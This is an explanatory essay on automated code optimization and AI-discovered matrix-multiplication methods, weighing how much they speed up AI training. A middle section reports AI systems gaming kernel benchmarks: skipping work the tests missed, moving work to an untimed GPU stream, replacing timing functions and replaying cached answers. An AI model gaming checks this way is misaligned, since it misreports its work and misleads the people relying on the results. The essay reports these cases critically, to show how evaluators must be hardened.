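*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a tool that starts with one program and changes it at random instead of trying every possible program. Each version gets a score, where lower is better, equal to the number of wrong bits in its outputs on the test inputs plus an estimate of its running time. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score by d, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant, so it accepts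 small increases more often than large ones. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve. Counting wrong bits also guides the search, because a nearly correct program scores better than one that is mostly wrong. A separate checker then proves that the most promising candidates match the original. It can handle fewer than 100 programs a second, which is too slow for use at every step.

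For a routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, STOKE produced code that was 16 lines shorter than the GCC compiler's fully optimized version and 1.6 times as fast. It was also slightly faster than the experts' handwritten version. GCC's code built up a large product from four smaller multiplications, while STOKE's used a single instruction, which the search had found without being directed to look for it. AlphaDev later worked on the same kind of short program.

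The original STOKE could handle only code without loops, and a matrix product consists of three nested loops. STOKE's developers describe it as a research prototype that isn't ready for general use. Superoptimization of single instructions therefore did little for AI directly, but it became more useful once researchers applied it to larger building blocks.

### Tools built for neural networks

Neural networks are built from operations on whole matrices and tensors. Several tools for optimizing these operations use an idea from Halide, a programming language for image processing. A Halide user writes the algorithm, which defines what to compute, separately from the schedule, which defines how: the order of the loops, the block sizes, and where to keep intermediate results. A search program can then change the schedule without affecting the answer.

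*TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks and the chips that run them. TVM builds each schedule from small transformations that preserve the result, so all its candidates are correct. In one example, it cuts a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices into 8 × 8 blocks to match a chip instruction that multiplies blocks of that size. TVM also merges neighboring operations into one kernel where it can, so the chip doesn't have to write out the intermediate results and read them back. This alone made several small workloads 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Overall, networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as in existing software that used hand-optimized libraries.

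There are far too many schedules to time them all. TVM's AutoTVM component, described in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (2018), trains a statistical model on the timings collected so far and uses it to predict which candidates are worth running. Training on one operation also speeds up the search for schedules for other operations.

People still had to write a template for each operation, specifying the program's structure and leaving only the numbers to be tuned. TVM had more than 15,000 lines of these templates. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a few general rules. One rule, for instance, cuts any operation that reuses data into blocks at several levels. Ansor applies the rules to an operation's mathematical definition to produce program outlines, fills in the details at random, and improves the resulting programs by mutation and recombination, using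 a learned model to pick good candidates. Compared with the best existing tools, it sped up neural networks by up to 3.8 times on an Intel processor, 2.6 times on an ARM processor and 1.7 times on an Nvidia GPU. For most operations, the earlier search tools could not have produced the best program Ansor found.

Unlike TVM and Ansor, which leave the mathematics as the user wrote it, some tools rewrite it, for example by replacing two operations with one that gives the same result. According to *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019), TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, did this with about 200 rules that engineers had written by hand in some 53,000 lines of code. The TASO system generates such rules automatically. It is a superoptimizer whose basic steps are matrix operations rather than processor instructions, though people must still supply a fast kernel for each operation.

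*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) searched over the mathematics, the schedule and the kernels together. One example is a step in many language models that divides each row of a matrix by a measure of the row's size, then multiplies the matrix by a table of weights. Existing tools ran this as two kernels, passing the intermediate result through main memory. Mirage moved the division to the end, which gives the same result and lets a single kernel compute the row sizes and the product at the same time. This kernel ran 1.9 times as fast as the existing ones on one Nvidia GPU and 1.6 times as fast on a newer one.

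Mirage tries every combination of operations up to a fixed number, as Massalin's program did, but it drops partial programs that cannot lead to the right formula. If the goal is XZ + YZ, it keeps a partial program that computes X + Y, since multiplying that by Z gives the goal, and drops one that computes XY. This cut the search for the example with the row sizes from more than ten hours to 28 seconds. Searches for other programs take up to four hours.

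Mirage checks a candidate program by running it and the original on random whole numbers. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime, which avoids rounding errors. Wu and colleagues proved that for a large class of neural network operations, running enough of these tests makes the chance of accepting a wrong program as small as one likes. Their software ran only one test per candidate and used small primes, so the proof did not fully cover their results, but they never saw a wrong program pass.

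Mirage made six common components of neural networks run 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best alternative, and complete models run 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as they do in PyTorch, another widely used framework. It also rediscovered FlashAttention, a method for computing attention that experts had designed by hand.

Research on these tools has continued alongside discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict how each choice of schedule changes a program, and uses it to guide search inside TVM. This search finds programs about as good as Ansor's with a tenth as many timing runs.

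### What the tools know about AI

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training a neural network, and ATLAS speeds it up by generating code and timing it. Whaley and colleagues had scientific modeling in mind, where faster linear algebra lets researchers build more detailed models. But the same block sizes would suit matrices from a weather model and a neural network if the matrices had the same shapes. Wu and colleagues likewise timed Mirage's kernels on random numbers, since the running time depended only on the shapes.

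However, every tool described here looks for a faster way to compute the same result, and either never generates programs that compute something else or rejects them. These tools can bring a program closer to a chip's top speed, but they can't discover a better way to train a network, because a new training method gives different results. So they disprove premise 1 for one factor in effective compute but don't test it for the algorithmic multiplier.

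A defender of premise 1 could object that the larger speedups came from tools designed for AI. Chen and colleagues describe TVM as a solution to problems specific to deep learning. Mirage's correctness proof covers division and exponentials because neural networks use them in normalization and activation functions. On this view, the speedups depended on knowledge of machine learning that the designers built into the tools.

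The objection is right about where some of the gains came from, and it rules out TVM and Mirage as examples of tools with no connection to AI. But the built-in knowledge is mostly a list of operations, some rules of algebra and a description of how chips store data. It includes nothing about how networks learn, and ATLAS and FFTW had none of it. Some of the tools do use machine learning to predict which programs will be fast, but they base those predictions on program timings, not on facts about neural networks. Ansor also weakens the objection, because it replaced TVM's thousands of lines of expert templates with general rules and found faster programs.

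Ansor does need a definition of the operation, which for matrix multiplication is a single line. Somebody has to know that neural networks depend on that operation and that a faster version would be valuable. So a weaker form of premise 1 still holds, namely that someone involved must know about machine learning. But this offers little reassurance, because AI developers already have that knowledge and can write the line themselves.

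The evidence is weaker for training, because the speedups for complete networks were measured on models that had already been trained. Training uses the same kinds of operation, so faster kernels should help there too, but a kernel that runs twice as fast shortens a training run only in proportion to the time the run spends on that kernel.

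## From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The formula for how much a faster kernel shortens a whole run bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Count the length of the old run as 1. If a kernel takes up a share f of the run and its new version has a speedup of s, then

new time = (1 − f) + f/s.

The term 1 − f is the rest of the run, which takes as long as before. The saving is therefore f × (1 − 1/s), which is never more than f. The table gives this saving as a percentage of the whole run.

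| Kernel's share of the run (f) | s = 1.23 | s = 2 | s = 10 | Kernel takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

A 1.23-fold speedup on a kernel that takes up half the run saves about twice as much time as a tenfold speedup on a kernel that takes up 5% of it. Each further speedup of the same kernel saves less time, because the kernel's share of the run shrinks. The formula assumes that nothing else runs while the kernel runs. If the chips would have to wait for data from one another anyway, a faster kernel may save no time.

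### The Gemini kernel

Google's engineers write custom kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX, the software framework behind Gemini. An important one multiplies matrices and needs a block size for each product. The best size depends on the shapes of the two matrices, the chip and the compiler. According to Novikov and colleagues, it also depends on the memory needs of neighboring operations and on any extra operations merged into the kernel.

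Engineers usually deal with this in one of two ways. Autotuning finds a good block size for a particular shape, but a researcher who changes the shape has to stop and tune again. A written rule that gives a block size for any shape avoids the wait, but takes experts a long time to work out. Google already had such a rule, and AlphaEvolve's task was to write a better one.

The team automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with in practice. The evaluator used half of these shapes to test each candidate rule, running the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes the rule chose and measuring the time. The team kept the other half for a final test, since a rule that does well on familiar shapes may do badly on new ones. As with an autotuner, no candidate could make the kernel's results wrong.

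AlphaEvolve's rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers would have needed several months, or weeks according to Novikov and colleagues' announcement. Google now uses the rule in production.

Novikov and colleagues do not give the kernel's share of the training time, but Amdahl's formula does. If a 23% speedup means s = 1.23, then

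f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5.3%.

If the 23% is instead a reduction in the kernel's running time, the kernel's share of training time is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Both estimates are rough. The 1% is probably rounded, so a share anywhere from about 2% to 8% would fit, and the 23% is an average that may not reflect how often Gemini's training uses each shape.

The share is only 5% probably because the rule covers just one of the kernels that compute matrix products, which together make up most of the work of training. Even if this kernel took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter, and a second speedup of 23% would save about 0.8%.

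The 23% is relative to the experts' rule, not to an autotuner that searches separately for each shape. An autotuner that timed every allowed block size for a given shape would find one at least as good as any rule could pick. So a tool with no more knowledge of AI than ATLAS could probably have matched the 23%, if someone reran it for each new shape. AlphaEvolve contributed a rule that also works for shapes nobody has tuned, which it wrote in days.

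### What the other AlphaEvolve figures measure

AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster by editing the code that Google's compiler produces, which people rarely touch because it is meant for debugging. The surrounding code, which prepares the inputs and processes the outputs, became 15% faster. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

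This result is for inference (running a finished model), not training. The kernel came from a model that Google runs at large scale on GPUs. Training also needs the backward pass through attention, which inference doesn't use. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much of the model's running time the kernel takes up, so the 32% can't be converted into a saving for the whole model.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power use, not to make it faster. Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. However, software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve. In a 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff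 Dean, on a counterintuitive circuit from AlphaEvolve that went into the next generation of TPUs, but they don't say how much it saves.

The update also contains the largest training speedups. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the type of network behind language models) and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, made its force-field models (which predict the forces between atoms) about four times faster to train and run.

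The update doesn't describe the original code, the hardware or the changes, but the formula shows that the changes must have been broad. To halve training time, AlphaEvolve had to improve code that took up at least half of it, and for a fourfold speedup, at least three quarters. Klarna's better quality also suggests that AlphaEvolve changed the model or the training method, because a faster kernel that computes the same result doesn't change quality. If so, Klarna's gain comes at least partly from the algorithmic multiplier, which the older tools cannot affect.

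These figures come only from Google. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeat the 23% and the 1% in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, but they also work for Google. Outsiders can't measure either figure because they don't have the necessary Gemini code.

### Why less-tuned code gains more

Klarna's gain was many times Gemini's 1%, probably because Klarna's code started much further from the hardware's limits. Gemini is enormously expensive to train, and Google has experts who tune its kernels, so they had already made the easy improvements. A company with fewer specialists may have slow code throughout its training program, which makes both s and f large in Amdahl's formula.

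In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of OpenEvolve to speed up three pieces of AI software. The largest speedup, 14.59 times, was on a module that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released with a research paper. Nobody had tuned this code yet, and it spent time on Python control logic and unnecessary data movement.

The other two pieces belonged to established programs for running language models, so Du and colleagues could also measure the effect on the whole system. In LMDeploy, a kernel that was 1.36 times as fast raised the number of tokens processed per second by between 1.85% and 3%. In SGLang, a kernel was 4.78 times as fast, but the time to answer a set of requests typically fell by only half a percent, and it rose slightly in one of 24 test settings. By Amdahl's formula, the LMDeploy kernel had taken up roughly 7% to 11% of the time and the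 SGLang kernel less than 1%, which is why the larger kernel speedup saved less time overall. All of these tests were on inference.

The best evidence for training comes from Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* They timed every kernel in several AI programs on an Nvidia A100 GPU. They assumed that the standard libraries for matrix products, attention and convolutions (the main operation in many image models) were already optimal, and that most other arithmetic could be improved.

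| Model in training | Time in kernels counted as optimal | Time in kernels open to improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 14 billion parameters | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Recommender system | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Image classifier | 29.0% | 55.3% |

In the language model, another 18.2% of the time went to the optimizer step, which updates the weights. For each of the model's 14.7 billion weights, the chip has to read the weight, read its correction and write the new value. This moves six bytes per weight, or 88 billion bytes in total. The chip can move roughly 1.5 trillion bytes a second in practice, so the step should take 59 milliseconds, and the measured time was 56. A better kernel can't help, because the memory traffic already accounts for all of the time.

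The part open to improvement gets smaller as language models grow. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it was only 8.9% of the inference time, while four matrix multiplication kernels took up 82.8%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate realistic savings of about 1% to 2.5% of the running time for language models, which have the largest computing budgets, and 6% to 9% for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. Recommender systems spend much of their time looking things up in large tables, an operation that software developers have worked on less than matrix multiplication.

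The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that nobody can improve the standard matrix kernels. AlphaEvolve achieved its 23% gain on a matrix kernel that Google's experts had already worked on. Under Agarwal and colleagues' method, a kernel like Gemini's might have counted as optimal, and the estimate would have missed that gain. The two cases differ, though, because Nvidia's library had been tuned for the A100 for years, while Google wanted a rule that would help it write good kernels for new hardware. The best block sizes change with the chip, so each new generation brings back some room for improvement.

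Tuning may also bring little or no speedup. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 block-size settings on each of nine kernels that a language model had written, and the kernels together ran only 1.2% faster. For seven of the nine, the model's first choice was the best setting or within 2% of it.

### Kernels by general language models

Since 2025, general language models have been able to write working kernels without a specialized discovery system around them. The standard test is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model receives PyTorch code, from a single operation up to a complete neural network, and must write faster code that computes the same result.

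In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single operations. After separate checks, 22 of the 56 kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch's best version, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. The best open-weight model they tested produced three such kernels. If GPT-5.6 did equally well on the 16.1% of language model training time that is open to improvement, the formula gives a saving of about 1.2%. Agarwal and colleagues expect newer models to beat this success rate, but not to change the kernels' shares of the running time.

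*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the measured speedups depend on how PyTorch is set up for the comparison. The usual test runs PyTorch at full precision. On recent Nvidia chips, one line of code switches matrix products to a slightly less precise format, which can make them up to eight times as fast. A kernel could therefore look much faster than PyTorch just because it used a setting that most engineers turn on anyway. With that setting also turned on for PyTorch, and with stricter tests of correctness, the average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning they were slower than PyTorch. Kernels from the six other models did worse.

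The kernels can be useful even when their average speedup is below 1. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the short chains of operations and 32% of the complete networks. An engineer can keep the faster kernels and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models no chance to test and improve their kernels. Du and colleagues let several models work through 40 rounds, with the error messages and timings from earlier rounds in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat PyTorch on 77% of tasks, with an average speedup of 3.33. The 3.33 isn't comparable with the 0.88, because Du and colleagues measured against PyTorch's slower default mode and used a kind of average that a few huge speedups can dominate. But the result suggests that search still helps, even when a strong general model writes the code.

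### Speedups that came from a flawed evaluator

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a discovery system that turns PyTorch code into kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x". Users soon found problems with the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Sakana then found that the system had exploited loopholes in the evaluator. In its apology, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company promised a revised paper.

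Later measurements found a much smaller gain. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports a median speedup of 0.82 for the kernels Sakana released, compared with the original 1.13, and only 22 kernels that beat PyTorch, compared with Sakana's count of 63. A new run of the same method with the loophole closed reached 1.10, so the method works, but only modestly.

Sakana's own researchers also studied the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system got an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known flaws. On a more robust set of tasks, the system made forward passes up to 2.5 times as fast, but the gains on backward passes were smaller. This matters for training, where most of the arithmetic is in the backward pass.

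Some false speedups occur when a kernel skips part of the work and the tests don't detect it. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel by GPT-5.5 for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel could return them unchanged, and it scored a speedup of 374. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that scored a speedup of 283 but filled in only 0.3% of its output. The test accepted any answer within 0.01 of the right one, and the right answers were around 0.0000025, so a table full of zeros would have passed.

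Other kernels do all the work but distort the timing. A GPU can run several queues of work at once, called streams, and the original KernelBench timed only one of them. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to move its work to another stream, which produced a reported 18-fold speedup even though the code ran no faster.

Removing such loopholes takes constant work. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to compute at lower precision than the task allowed. Other submissions replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times, or saved the correct answers during the correctness test and replayed them during the timed run.

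The Gemini evaluator was much harder to cheat because a candidate rule could only choose block sizes. It could not skip work or tamper with the timing. Evaluators that accept whole programs, as most kernel benchmarks do, need far more protection.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies also test how well their models speed up AI training. The website Data Science Dojo, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 made the training of a small AI model 69.61 times as fast. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, it reports a 2.5-fold speedup on GPU kernels for deep learning models. Both figures come from Anthropic alone.

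By Amdahl's formula, a run can become 69.61 times as fast only if the improved code took up at least 98.6% of the original time, so nearly all of the starting program's running time was avoidable. This is a good test of a model's engineering skill, but a company's main training run has far less waste.

By September 2026, recent models had passed the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic no longer ran them, according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Mythos 5.1 a contest in training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's public models, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. METR found current models especially strong where progress is easy to measure and feedback is plentiful, as is true of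 kernel tuning. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in open-ended research.

Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research that it could attribute to AI, although the company notes that these measures lag behind events. Here too, a gain in one part of the work leads to a smaller gain overall. In a survey about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff's estimate was too high.

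## What AI has found about multiplying matrices

The faster kernels described so far arrange the same multiplications more efficiently, whereas a scheme of lower rank needs fewer of them. Since AI training consists mostly of matrix products, lower-rank schemes seem to be the most direct way for pure mathematics to reduce the computation training requires. AI systems have found many such schemes since 2022, and in 2026 OpenAI proved how far the approach can go for very large matrices.

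### Strassen's seven multiplications

Write a 2 × 2 matrix with a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ in its bottom row, and number the entries of the second matrix (b) and of the product (c) in the same way. The textbook method computes

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃, c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄,

which takes eight multiplications. Strassen's scheme from 1969 computes these seven products instead:

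- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The answer is then

c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄, c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

The second entry, m₃ + m₅, is the easiest to check. It expands to a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄, and the two a₁b₄ terms cancel to leave a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. The other entries work the same way, with more terms cancelling.

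The scheme is of little use for single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions from 4 to 18. It helps with large matrices because it never relies on the rule that xy = yx. That rule doesn't hold for matrices in general, but the rules the scheme does use all hold, so a₁, b₁ and the rest can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program divides each into four 512 × 512 blocks and computes seven products of blocks, each in the same way. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the program has performed 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million. The textbook method takes 8¹⁰, or about 1,074 million.

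Each doubling of the side n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. If n = 2ᵏ, the scheme takes 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.81. When the recursion continues down to single entries, the scheme also uses almost six additions for every multiplication. These additions increase the total number of operations at every size, but the total still grows as n^2.81.

### Why rank counts multiplications

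Strassen's product m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) shows how one product fits into the multiplication tensor, the table from which AlphaTensor's game starts. The factor a₁ from the first matrix gives u = (1, 0, 0, 0), and b₂ − b₄ from the second gives v = (0, 1, 0, −1). Both c₂ and c₄ include m₃, so w = (0, 1, 0, 1). The resulting table has four nonzero entries: 1 at position (1, 2, 2), −1 at (1, 4, 2), 1 at (1, 2, 4) and −1 at (1, 4, 4). Only the first is among the eight 1s of the multiplication tensor. The tables for m₅, m₆ and m₁ cancel the other three.

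A scheme has one rank-one table for each multiplication, and its rank is the number of tables. The lists u, v and w also require additions and multiplications by fixed numbers such as −1 or ½, which the rank does not count.

Mathematicians have had fast ways to compute the lowest possible rank of a two-dimensional table of numbers for two centuries. For three-dimensional tables, Fawzi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in general. Even for two 3 × 3 matrices, the minimum number of multiplications is unknown. The textbook method takes 27, and the best known method, from 1976, takes 23.

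An n × n scheme of rank R, applied recursively, multiplies large N × N matrices with about N^(logₙ R) multiplications. For the 3 × 3 record, this gives N^2.854, which is more than Strassen's scheme needs. A 3 × 3 scheme would need rank 21 or lower to do better than Strassen's.

Researchers have not found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with fewer than 23 multiplications, so they have tried to reduce the number of additions instead. *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Stapleton, 2025) reduces it from 61 to 60. The method trains a very small neural network to multiply matrices, using only random matrices and their products as training data. The network's single middle layer has room for only 23 products, and training gradually forces every weight to −1, 0 or 1, so an exact scheme can be read from the weights at the end. The whole search takes about five and a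 half seconds on a laptop.

### The schemes found by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor's best-known scheme multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Using Strassen's scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49, and nobody had beaten that in 50 years. But AlphaTensor's scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted terms that appear twice cancel in that arithmetic but would stay in the answer with ordinary numbers, so the scheme can't be used for the matrices in a neural network.

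AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different 4 × 4 schemes of rank 49 for ordinary numbers, but none of rank 48. Its clearest improvement for ordinary numbers was in multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix, where it reduced the record from 80 multiplications to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also combined its small schemes to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes, with sides of up to 12.

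AlphaEvolve beat the best known rank for 14 sizes in 2025, including 4 × 4, where it found a scheme of rank 48. Novikov and colleagues point out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these cannot be applied recursively. (Such methods typically depend on xy = yx, which fails for blocks.)

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It also gives correct answers for ordinary matrices, but multiplying two complex numbers takes a computer at least three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme saves nothing on a single pair of ordinary 4 × 4 matrices. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found an equivalent scheme that also uses 48 multiplications but needs only fractions, and it works in any number system where one can divide by 2.

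The table compares some of these schemes. The last column gives the power of N that results from applying each one recursively. A rectangular scheme first has to be made into a square one. Exchanging the roles of the three matrices gives schemes of the same rank for the rotated shapes, and combining these gives a square scheme.

| Product | Textbook method | Earlier record | New rank | System | Power of N |
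|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | AlphaTensor | 2.777 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 76 | AlphaTensor | 2.821 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve | 2.792 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 6 | 72 | 56 | 54 | AlphaEvolve | 2.798 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 84 | 66 | 63 | AlphaEvolve | 2.805 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 120 | 93 | 90 | AlphaEvolve | 2.820 |

The gains are small. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices saves 2%, and AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements range from 1.3% to 4.5%. Strassen's scheme, used twice, had already saved 23% of the textbook method's 64 multiplications. Only three of the 14 new schemes (those for 4 × 4, 3 × 4 by 4 × 6, and 3 × 4 by 4 × 7) would beat Strassen's on large matrices.

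The 2% reduction compounds because it applies again at each round of recursion. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, six rounds of the 48-multiplication scheme take 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's scheme.

### The exponent

A better scheme might exist at any of infinitely many matrix sizes. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n at which the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can grow under any possible scheme, up to arbitrarily small margins in the exponent. Strassen's scheme proves that ω is at most 2.81. It can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries.

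Most later progress on ω did not produce a scheme that a person could write down. For 40 years, all improvements relied on the laser method. It starts from a calculation that takes little computation but isn't a matrix product, combines a huge number of copies of it, and discards parts until separate matrix products remain. Working out how much to discard is a numerical optimization problem, and any valid solution proves an upper bound on ω. By 2025 this method had given ω < 2.371339.

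In August 2026 AlphaEvolve helped to lower the bound on the exponent to 2.371177. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) first rewrote the optimization problem so that they could solve a larger version of it, with 7 million adjustable numbers compared with about 25,000 for the previous record. They solved it with gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, and lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved their optimization program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162, so AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of it. If only the exponent mattered, the total reduction would save 0.15% of the operations when multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices.

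### Nine fourths

OpenAI's result of October 2 proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, a step about 750 times as large. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the proof. No part of the proof resembles a search for low-rank schemes with an evaluator that counts multiplications.

The proof builds matrix products out of products of polynomials, which take unusually few multiplications to compute. The product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 points determine it. One can therefore evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply each pair of values and reconstruct the product from the results. This takes a + b − 1 multiplications, while the textbook method takes ab.

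The simplified version by Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, shows where the number 9/4 comes from. Let the yield of a polynomial product be the amount of matrix multiplication one can extract from it, measured in textbook multiplications and averaged over many copies. The yield has three useful properties:

- A polynomial of length 1 times one of length b is already a small matrix product, a single number times a row of b numbers. Its yield is b.
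- Two products of lengths a and b, with the first polynomial in common, can be traded for one of lengths a and b − 1 and one of lengths a and b + 1. So as b grows, each further unit of length adds no more to the yield than the one before.
- A product of lengths a and 4a − 1 can be turned into three products of lengths a and a. So making b about four times as long at least triples the yield.

If both polynomials start at length a and the second is lengthened in steps of 1% of a, about 300 steps make it four times as long and add at least 200% to the yield. The early steps add the most, so the first adds at least the average, two thirds of a percent. The same holds for the other polynomial. Lengthening both by 1% therefore raises the yield by at least 4/3 of a percent, so the yield grows at least as fast as a^(4/3).

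A matrix product worth W textbook multiplications has a side of W^(1/3), so the best methods need about W^(ω/3) multiplications for it. They can't need more than the 2a − 1 multiplications that the polynomial product took, or the polynomials would provide a better method. With W = a^(4/3), this gives

a^(4ω/9) ≤ 2a − 1.

If ω were larger than 9/4, the left side would outgrow the right for large a. So ω is at most 9/4.

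The new ingredient is a proof that yields add up even when several products share one of their inputs. Doğan and colleagues show that applying this rule to a small calculation Strassen published in 1987 gives ω < 2.3212 in a few lines, well below any bound the laser method had achieved since.

Other researchers quickly found their own proofs. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the result from the complex numbers to every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, including arithmetic modulo 2. It also proves that no combination of these particular ingredients gives a bound below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) turn the argument into explicit algorithms, which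 OpenAI's proof had not provided. Doğan and colleagues checked their version with Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. If a method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually be smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean version. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt this version from scratch and passed it through two separate checking programs.

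### What the exponent means at real sizes

A method with a lower exponent eventually needs fewer multiplications as matrices grow, but the exponent doesn't show how large the matrices must be. Suppose a method multiplies two n × n matrices using 10²⁰ × n^2.25 multiplications. Its exponent is 2.25, compared with 3 for the textbook method, but it needs fewer multiplications only when n is above about 5 × 10²⁶. No computer could store a matrix that large.

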